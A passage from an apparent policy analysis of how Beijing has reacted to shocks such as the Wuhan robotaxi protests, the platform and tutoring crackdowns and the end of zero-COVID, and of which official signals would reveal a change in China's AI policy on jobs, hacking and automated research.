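Sources disagree about when the authorities paused approvals in response. Caixin Global (2025) describes a six-month "policy cooling-off period" that ended with new regulations in December, so the pause would have begun around mid-2024. Unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* put the freeze in late 2024 and the resumption in early 2025. On either account, officials reacted within months and the pause was short. Wuhan's new rules, which took effect in March 2025, were meant to help commercialize robotaxis. The drivers had won a delay, but neither account mentions compensation or a cap on the fleet.

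A technical failure had a greater effect. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan's streets and stranded their passengers. The service shut down in the city the next day, and regulators stopped issuing new permits anywhere in China. They resumed in July after a safety review, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By 3 August passengers in three districts of Wuhan could order rides again, the Chinese news site ifeng reports.

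The 2024 pause had stopped expansion but left the existing cars on the road. So officials were quicker to remove robotaxis for blocking traffic than for threatening jobs, though they may also have found a safety problem easier to fix. Bloomberg took the resumption as a sign that competition with the United States had become a priority again. If Bloomberg is right, the Wuhan case supports Scanlon's view for the first few months after a protest and Chan's view after that.

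### The campaigns against platforms and tutoring

Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech on 24 October 2020. Ten days later the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, his payments and lending company, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised about $34 billion, more than any before it. Regulators already had doubts about Ant's lending, so the speech probably affected the timing more than the decision to act.

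The campaign then spread to other companies. The market regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in April 2021 and Meituan $530 million that October. The Cyberspace Administration investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and later fined it more than $1 billion. The leadership's slogan for the campaign was preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital".

The tutoring industry fell even faster. In March 2021 Xi publicly criticised tutoring companies. The reform commission he chairs approved a plan in May, and the general offices of the Party and the State Council published it on 24 July. Companies that taught school subjects to children up to about 15 had to become non-profits. They could no longer raise money on the stock market, or teach at weekends or during school holidays. Beijing wanted to reduce the pressure on children and the cost to parents, which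 it thought was discouraging people from having more children.

By February 2022 the number of physical tutoring centres for school subjects had fallen by 92%, according to the education ministry. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, had dismissed 60,000 people. Many tutors were young graduates, and youth unemployment was already above 16% when Beijing announced the ban. The labour authorities offered job fairs and training but nothing like the re-employment centres of the 1990s. Scanlon's argument depends on Beijing being especially careful with the jobs of educated city dwellers, which it was not in this case.

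Both campaigns eased. In April 2022, as lockdowns damaged the economy, the Politburo promised to support the platforms, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other business leaders to a meeting. The tutoring ban is still in force, but by 2024 officials were tolerating much of the business that had survived or gone underground.

These cases support the view that the Party will limit powerful industries it doesn't fully control, even at great expense. But it acted unilaterally, in industries where falling behind the United States mattered little. Banning Saturday maths lessons, for example, gave no American company an advantage over China. The campaigns therefore make it more plausible that Beijing would restrain a Chinese AI laboratory that defied it, but they are little evidence of whether it would agree to limits with Washington.

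### The end of zero-COVID

China spent almost three years trying to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with lockdowns, mass testing and compulsory quarantine. Xi defended the policy at the Party congress in October 2022. On 11 November the government loosened some quarantine rules. On 24 November a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Urumqi, where residents had been under lockdown for months. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some protesters called for Xi to step down. On 7 December the State Council's pandemic task force abandoned most of the policy.

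The protests can't have been the only cause, because the loosening began before them. The Omicron variant was already spreading despite the controls, and cities were running out of money for testing. The economy grew by only 3% that year, against a target of about 5.5%. The protests most likely made the leadership quickly finish the loosening it had already started.

China had prepared badly for the end of its zero-COVID policy. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the next five weeks, while researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months. In February 2023 the leadership declared a "decisive victory". It did not return to lockdowns or publish an account of what had gone wrong.

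Official speeches in October 2022 suggested that zero-COVID would continue, but Beijing abandoned it in December. The absence of a crash AI programme from today's speeches and plans is similarly weak evidence about what Beijing would do a month after a shock, and so is the absence of limits on advanced AI. The case therefore lends some support to both the mobilisation view and the limits view. But ending zero-COVID mostly required officials to stop doing things, whereas a race would require chips that China doesn't have and an agreed limit would require Washington's consent. An order forbidding Chinese laboratories to publish a dangerous model would need neither, so it could come as quickly as the December reversal.

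### How fast Beijing acts, and when

| Case | Delay | Who acted, and how | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-enterprise layoffs | About ten years from the first mass layoffs to national support | Party leadership and State Council, through layoff quotas and re-employment centres | Wide use of AI; the support for workers partly fits jobs and order |
| Delivery riders | Ten and a half months from the article | Seven national bodies, through guidelines | Jobs and order |
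| Wuhan robotaxis | A few months from the petitions | Regulators, by withholding permits | Jobs and order at first, then wide use |
| Internet platforms | Ten days from Ma's speech | Financial regulators, then others, through a halted listing and fines | Limits, but only at home |
| Tutoring | Four and a half months from Xi's criticism | Party and State Council offices, through a joint policy | Limits, but only at home |
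| Zero-COVID | 13 days from the fire | State Council task force, by lifting controls | Mobilisation or limits |

Beijing moved fastest when top leaders already wanted a change and officials only had to forbid or stop something, and much more slowly when it had to pay people or build a service. Riders' injury insurance began as a pilot in July 2022 and was due to be extended nationwide from July 2026, according to Global Times' *China seeks public comment for labor protection rules covering flexible workers* (2026). With AI, regulators could suspend a product within days, but decent support for displaced office workers would probably take years to set up.

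These cases probably make Beijing look more responsive than it is, because it acted in all of them. It has discussed a nationwide tax on homes for well over a decade without introducing one, although cities badly need the money.

AI could also displace people too gradually to cause a single shock like the Urumqi fire. The party-state could still respond, since delivery times had been shrinking for years before one article made them a national scandal. But that article described accidents and deaths, and a journalist would have much less to report about a company that hires fewer graduates.

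Displacement across many industries would also be harder to stop. Robotaxis need permits and tutoring centres need licences, which officials could withhold. Most office automation needs neither, and the October guidelines on AI and employment don't change that. If Beijing wanted to slow office automation quickly, it could most easily restrict the few companies that supply the AI models, but that would also slow the adoption of AI in factories and hospitals, which Beijing wants to encourage.

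Foreign competition makes job protection even less likely. The state enterprises cut jobs partly because they were losing customers to foreign firms, and the cuts continued as China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The robotaxi companies had American rivals, and their pause was short. If AI displaces office workers on a large scale, China will most likely repeat the pattern of Wuhan in 2024, with brief delays wherever people protest and then more automation.

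An accident might slow AI more than layoffs would. The robotaxi freeze of 2026 suggests that if an AI agent disabled a payment system or shut down a hospital's computers, regulators would suspend the service before investigating, even in an industry they wanted to promote. They would probably let the service resume within months, unless they concluded that nobody could make it safe.

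## Signals that would show a policy shift

The end of zero-COVID showed that official statements can be a poor guide to what Beijing will do next. Anyone watching for a similar change on AI has to find it among many plans, opinions and speeches, most of which change very little. A policy signal is an act or text that is more likely if policy has changed than if it hasn't. So a speech by Xi can be a weak signal if he would have given it anyway, and a minor change to a subsidy form can be a strong one.

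### Tests for a real change

A new text is more likely to mark a real change if it passes several of these tests:

1. The body that issued it has authority over everyone who must act.
2. Its verbs tell someone to do something, and don't just "encourage" or "explore".
3. Somebody has received money or staff to carry it out.
4. People who ignore it lose money, a licence or a promotion.
5. Other ministries repeat it in their own documents and give their own officials tasks.
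6. It imposes a cost on companies that the government favours.

The second test takes more than a keyword search. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sorts instructions in central documents from 1949 to early 2023 into five types: those that forbid, authorise, demand action under pressure, ask for flexible action or are deliberately ambiguous. The demanding type often comes with a binding target, a deadline or a performance review. Sun, Chang and colleagues told their coders not to rely on keywords, because a paragraph can contain the word "must" and still leave officials free to do as they like.

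About 91% of the instructions to officials on science and technology innovation were of the flexible type. An AI policy that gave officials a deadline and tied their performance reviews to meeting it would therefore stand out. The figure doesn't cover rules for companies, which can be much stricter.

The last test is the one Beijing is least likely to meet without a change in policy. It can express concern for workers without giving anything up, but making a successful AI company keep staff it doesn't need, or taking chips from Alibaba to give to a competitor, would hurt a company that Beijing wants to succeed.

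A phrase can also appear in high-level policy documents without binding anyone. Policymakers first spoke of an "employment-friendly development model" in May 2024, and in October 2025 the phrase entered the Party's recommendations for the five-year plan, according to Xinhua's *How China will construct employment-friendly development model*. A year later it was in the title of the State Council's guidelines on AI and jobs. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* reports that labour and planning departments at every level are to coordinate in carrying out the guidelines. After 29 months, the phrase had been repeated in high-ranking documents, but the buffer period for displaced workers was still voluntary.

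But Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, told *China Daily* that the guidelines are an important shift, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. She said the government used to let technology advance and leave the labour market to adapt, and would now coordinate the two from the start. She may be right about what the government now wants, though the guidelines have not yet made a favoured company give anything up.

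### How often AI policy changes direction

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) measures how often Chinese policy texts change direction. It compares pairs of paragraphs, one earlier and one later, to determine whether both concern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses that policy.

Experts labelled 1,000 pairs by hand, and the researchers used those labels to train a language model. The model agreed with the experts' labels about as well as two experts agreed with each other. It then classified pairs of AI-related texts from 1980 to 2024, including 65,311 in which the later text dates from Xi's time in power. In 60,951 of these, or 93%, the two texts concerned different policies. The other 4,360 divide as follows:

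| What the later text does | Pairs | Share of pairs on the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the policy | 3,109 | 71.3% |
| Expands it | 1,147 | 26.3% |
| Restricts it | 86 | 2.0% |
| Reverses it | 18 | 0.4% |

An expansion gives a policy more reach, money, duties or strictness, so a bigger subsidy for AI companies and a tougher safety rule both count as expansions. Relaxing a rule can count as a restriction. Chang and colleagues conclude that China's AI policy has not been the steady tightening that Western media often portray. The counts of expansions and restrictions can't show whether this is right, because many of the expansions may be tighter rules.

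Changes were more common in central texts than in provincial ones. Across all years, the model identified a change in 9.7% of pairs when the later text was national, 7.6% when it came from a ministry and 1.6% when it was provincial. Part of the gap arises because the two texts in a provincial pair were more often about different policies. Among Xi-era pairs on the same policy, about half of the central ones showed a change, compared with a quarter of the provincial ones.

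Provinces also range from 15.5% in Anhui to 0.5% in Jilin, which alone supplied more than a quarter of the provincial pairs. A new provincial AI plan is probably a local version of a decision Beijing has already made, though one from Anhui may deserve a closer look.

The study is better at showing what is normal than at counting rare events. In 20 cases, two experts both judged that a policy had continued, expanded or narrowed, but they chose the same one of those three labels in only seven. Reversals are easier to recognise because the texts often use words such as "repeal". But if the model mislabelled one in every 3,600 pairs as a reversal, those errors would account for all 18 reversals it found. The researchers also chose which texts to pair, their data end in 2024, and they had no access to classified or internal Party documents.

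Used cautiously, the figures give a base rate for changes in policy wording. Central texts routinely expand AI policies but very rarely reverse one openly. Beijing's strategy could change without such a reversal, since the government could start a crash programme without repealing anything. Some reversals may also matter little, as one of the 18 might only be a ministry cancelling an old subsidy.

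Officials also disguise changes. According to Chang and colleagues, a narrower policy may appear as an "optimisation", a broader one as a clause that "clarifies" an existing duty, and a repeal as one line in a routine list of outdated documents. The notice that ended most COVID controls in December 2022 was officially about "further optimizing" them. The best way to find such a change is to compare who has to do what in the old and new texts.

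### How much one signal should change an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing has decided to mobilise for a race. China's leading laboratories then all stop publishing research within a few weeks. The analyst thinks there was a 60% chance of this if Beijing had made that decision and a 10% chance if it hadn't. These numbers are invented.

Out of 100 such situations, Beijing would have mobilised in 20, and the laboratories would have gone quiet in 12 of those. They would also have gone quiet in 8 of the other 80. So mobilisation would explain 12 of the 20 silences, or 60%:

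0.20 × 0.60 ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.60

The estimate triples, but only because the signal is rare without mobilisation. If it has other common causes, it is worth much less:

| Chance of the signal without mobilisation | Estimate of mobilisation after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% (no change) |

The silence could also fit other views of Beijing. For example, a Party afraid of losing control of AI might tell laboratories to stop publishing. Suppose the analyst divides the remaining 80% into 25% for the view that jobs and order come first, 35% for wide use of AI and 20% for limits. If the silence had a 10% chance under each of the first two and a 50% chance under limits, its overall chance without mobilisation would be 20%. Seeing the silence would then raise the probability of mobilisation to 43% and that of limits to 36%.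 The analyst would know that something had probably changed, but not whether Beijing was speeding up AI development or restricting it.

In the policy-change study, about half of the central pairs on the same AI policy showed an expansion under Xi. Suppose, very roughly, that the State Council had a 90% chance of expanding a given AI policy if it had mobilised and a 50% chance otherwise. Seeing an expansion would then raise the estimated chance that it had mobilised only from 20% to 31%.

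Repetition across ministries needs similar care. Two independent signals, each as strong as the first, would raise the estimate from 20% to 90%. But if the industry ministry would repeat whatever the planners said, its document adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 60%. Repetition is good evidence that officials are taking an instruction seriously, but much weaker evidence of why the leadership gave it.

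### Signals on jobs

| Signal | Where it would appear | View it supports | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compulsory buffer period before AI-related dismissals, with a fixed length and a penalty | A State Council regulation or an amended Labour Contract Law | Jobs and order | A city pilot that binds only companies taking a subsidy |
| Lower or later AI+ targets | A State Council document | Jobs and order | A new way of measuring AI use, or a shortage of chips |
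| Subsidies that a company must repay if it cuts staff | Funding notices from ministries and cities | Jobs and order | A condition that nobody checks |
| Office work added to the sectors whose jobs the state promises to stabilise | Employment plans and the premier's annual report | Jobs and order | A temporary response to a weak economy |
| A large central fund for displaced office workers, with no limit on layoffs | The national budget in March | Wide use | Existing training money under a new name |
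| National guidance that lets employers cite AI as grounds for dismissal | The Supreme People's Court or the labour ministry | Wide use | One local judgment |

A compulsory buffer period would be the clearest of these signals, because it would use binding language, carry penalties and cost companies money. It would also show that the labour ministry had won over the planners.

Lower AI+ targets would be a more ambiguous signal. The Belarusian news agency BelTA reported in October that AI penetration in China's key industries was above 80%. By that measure, industry has passed the 2027 target of 70% a year early. Officials who wanted slower office automation could therefore leave the targets alone and meet them with phones and factory equipment. They would be more likely to change subsidy conditions, which attract less attention.

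Another signal would be a change in the list of protected sectors. In June the State Council promised to stabilise jobs in light manufacturing, textiles, foreign trade and construction, according to Reuters' *China issues five-year employment plan, vows to keep job market stable*. Foreign trade employs many clerks, but most jobs in these sectors are hard to do entirely on a computer. If a later plan added banking, software or business services, that would be good evidence that the leadership had begun to worry about graduates' jobs as well as factory jobs.

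### Signals on hacking

| Signal | Where it would appear | View it supports | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on publishing the weights of all the strongest models | The final export-control list or a Cyberspace Administration rule | Mobilisation | Companies keeping models closed so that they can charge for them |
| A ban covering only models with dangerous hacking skills, matched by Washington | Statements and rules from both governments | Limits | Two separate bans with different aims |
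| Licences for building or using flaw-finding models | A rule from the Cyberspace Administration or the police ministry | Jobs and order | A voluntary certificate for security companies |
| A duty on banks and power companies to buy AI defences | Orders from their regulators and public tenders | Wide use | The campaign to replace foreign software |
| A fixed deadline for repairing flaws that AI finds, with no exception for the security services | Amended rules on reporting flaws | Jobs and order | A repair campaign before a Party congress |
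| Use of the incident channel that both governments confirm | Statements from Beijing and Washington | Limits | A test call, or a claim by one side |

The draft export controls of October already point towards the first signal, but the final text matters more. If it covered publication on Chinese websites, Beijing would give up much of the influence it has gained abroad through free models. Companies could carry on much as before if the controls covered only contracts with foreign customers.

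Licences for flaw-finding models would be harder to interpret, because a government worried about criminals and a security service looking for new contractors would both want to know who has such tools. The exemptions would help to distinguish the two motives. If even favoured companies such as 360 had to apply and were sometimes refused, that would suggest Beijing was mainly worried about misuse. If Beijing exempted companies working for the police or state security, it would probably be treating the models as both a threat and a weapon.

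### Signals on automated research

| Signal | Where it would appear | View it supports | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies' chips transferred to one research programme | Company accounts, cloud prices, complaints from customers | Mobilisation | A national computing network for ordinary users, or a shortage caused by American rules |
| Laboratories stopping papers, model releases and foreign travel at the same time | Journals, download sites, conference programmes | Mobilisation, or limits | Commercial secrecy and visa problems |
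| A binding target for automated research, with its own budget | A State Council plan or a revision of the five-year plan | Mobilisation | Old projects under a new name |
| A rush to buy every American chip that Washington allows | Customs data and chipmakers' accounts | Mobilisation | Stockpiling before new controls |
| A duty to report self-improving systems | A Cyberspace Administration rule or a mandatory standard | Limits, or mobilisation | Routine filing of the kind that already exists for algorithms |
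| A permit that officials can refuse, or an order to stop a training run | A State Council regulation or a company announcement | Limits | A technical failure or lack of money |

A warning about an intelligence explosion, even one in *Qiushi*, is not in the table because it gives nobody a task.

Pooled computing power is the signal that an ordinary programme could most easily produce. Beijing is reportedly preparing to spend $295 billion over five years on data centres. *Уперше з 1990-х*, an article on the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua that mentions the plan only briefly, says it would combine regional computing resources as far as possible. The Insider says the plan is meant to push Nvidia out of the Chinese market. Both also mention overtaking the United States. The spending comes to $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend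 in 2026.

A network of that kind could run office assistants for thousands of companies or serve one secret laboratory. Construction would look similar in either case, so who gets the chips is a more useful signal. If a single programme received tens of thousands of chips while paying customers had to wait, wide use of AI would no longer be a good explanation for the network.

A duty to report work on self-improving AI also fits both the limits view and the mobilisation view, because a government would need to know which laboratories are building it whether it wanted to restrain the work or take the laboratories over. The rule would support the limits view if it set a level of automation at which work had to stop until outsiders had tested the system. If officials then gave more chips and a guarded site to the laboratories that reported the most progress, that would support the mobilisation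 view.

### When figures disappear

On 15 August 2023 the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing China's youth unemployment rate. The rate had reached 21.3% in June, its third monthly record in a row, and was expected to rise further in July and August as new graduates looked for work, according to Trivium China's *Summertime sadness…suspended* (2023). DW's *China stops publishing youth unemployment data amid slump* (2023) reports that the bureau dropped its figures for every age group but still published the overall urban rate of 5.3%.

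The bureau had a plausible reason for suspending the youth unemployment rate. It said that its labour surveys needed improving, and its spokesman said that China had more than 65 million students aged 16 to 24 (Cheng, 2023, *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate*). The bureau also wanted more research on students who look for a job before they graduate (Gordon, 2023). Another problem, according to Trivium China, was that the figures included teenagers who wanted summer jobs but still relied on their families for money.

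But none of these problems was new, and the bureau could have kept publishing the old figures while it worked on better ones. It stopped just when the next figure was likely to be embarrassing. Both explanations are probably partly true, since the method needed fixing and the record rate made that urgent. The bureau resumed publication in January 2024 with students excluded, and the first new rate was 14.9%.

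A missing figure is most informative when it used to appear on a fixed schedule, related figures still come out and no replacement is ready. China's 2023 suspension of youth unemployment figures met all three conditions. It was good evidence that officials found youth unemployment sensitive, but little evidence of whether they would do anything for unemployed graduates.

The job-creation target that disappeared in 2026 is a less clear case. It was missing from the labour ministry's five-year plan of 9 July, which is separate from the State Council's employment plan of June. Earlier five-year plans had set targets of more than 50 million and then more than 55 million new urban jobs, according to UDN's *AI挑戰下 大陸5年規劃罕見未設定就業數字目標*. The new plan replaces the number with the phrase "considerable scale". The omission looks deliberate because the plan still sets many other numerical targets. These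 include 25 million unemployed people back in work, more than 50 million places in subsidised training and 35,000 postdoctoral researchers a year, according to Xinhua's *China pursues significant scale of new urban jobs in next five years* (2026).

China had created 60.32 million urban jobs by September 2025, beating its target of 55 million, so past failure can't explain why it dropped the numerical target. The China specialist Alexei Chigadaev told The Insider that the government dropped the number deliberately, to give itself more flexibility as it moves from preserving jobs to managing a transformation. Another possible reason is that the workforce is shrinking, and announcing a lower target would have been awkward.

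The premier's annual report in March 2027 should help show which explanation is right. If it again sets a target of 12 million jobs, the July omission was probably just caution about a five-year forecast. If it omits the annual target too, Beijing has probably stopped expecting to meet it. The target counts jobs created without subtracting jobs lost, so Beijing could meet it even in a year when AI destroyed more jobs than it created.

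### Why military and intelligence shifts are hardest to see

Most of the signals above depend on a document, a price or a company that outsiders can observe. The army rarely publishes its orders to the Cyberspace Force, and the Ministry of State Security doesn't publish its budget. The policy-change study excluded classified texts, so its counts would not include a classified decision to use AI for foreign hacking.

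Seeing no sign of a secret military AI programme is therefore almost no evidence that none exists. In the earlier example, the signal had a 60% chance of appearing if Beijing had mobilised, so its absence should lower the analyst's estimate of mobilisation from 20% to 10%. If the programme was secret and the signal had only a 15% chance of appearing, its absence would lower the estimate only to 19%.

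Outsiders usually learn about China's state hacking programmes from leaks, prosecutions and accusations by foreign governments. These often come years after the decision to start a programme, as with Volt Typhoon's presence in American networks, and the accusers usually have their own reasons for going public. Army tenders and job advertisements appear sooner, but they cover the least secret work. A tender for AI that finds software flaws also doesn't show whether the army plans to fix those flaws or exploit them.

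Secret programmes can leave gaps in the public record. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. A similar sign in China might be that well-known researchers from several AI companies stop publishing and speaking at conferences within the same few months. One company might do this to protect a product, but competitors would be less likely to do it at the same time unless someone had told them to.
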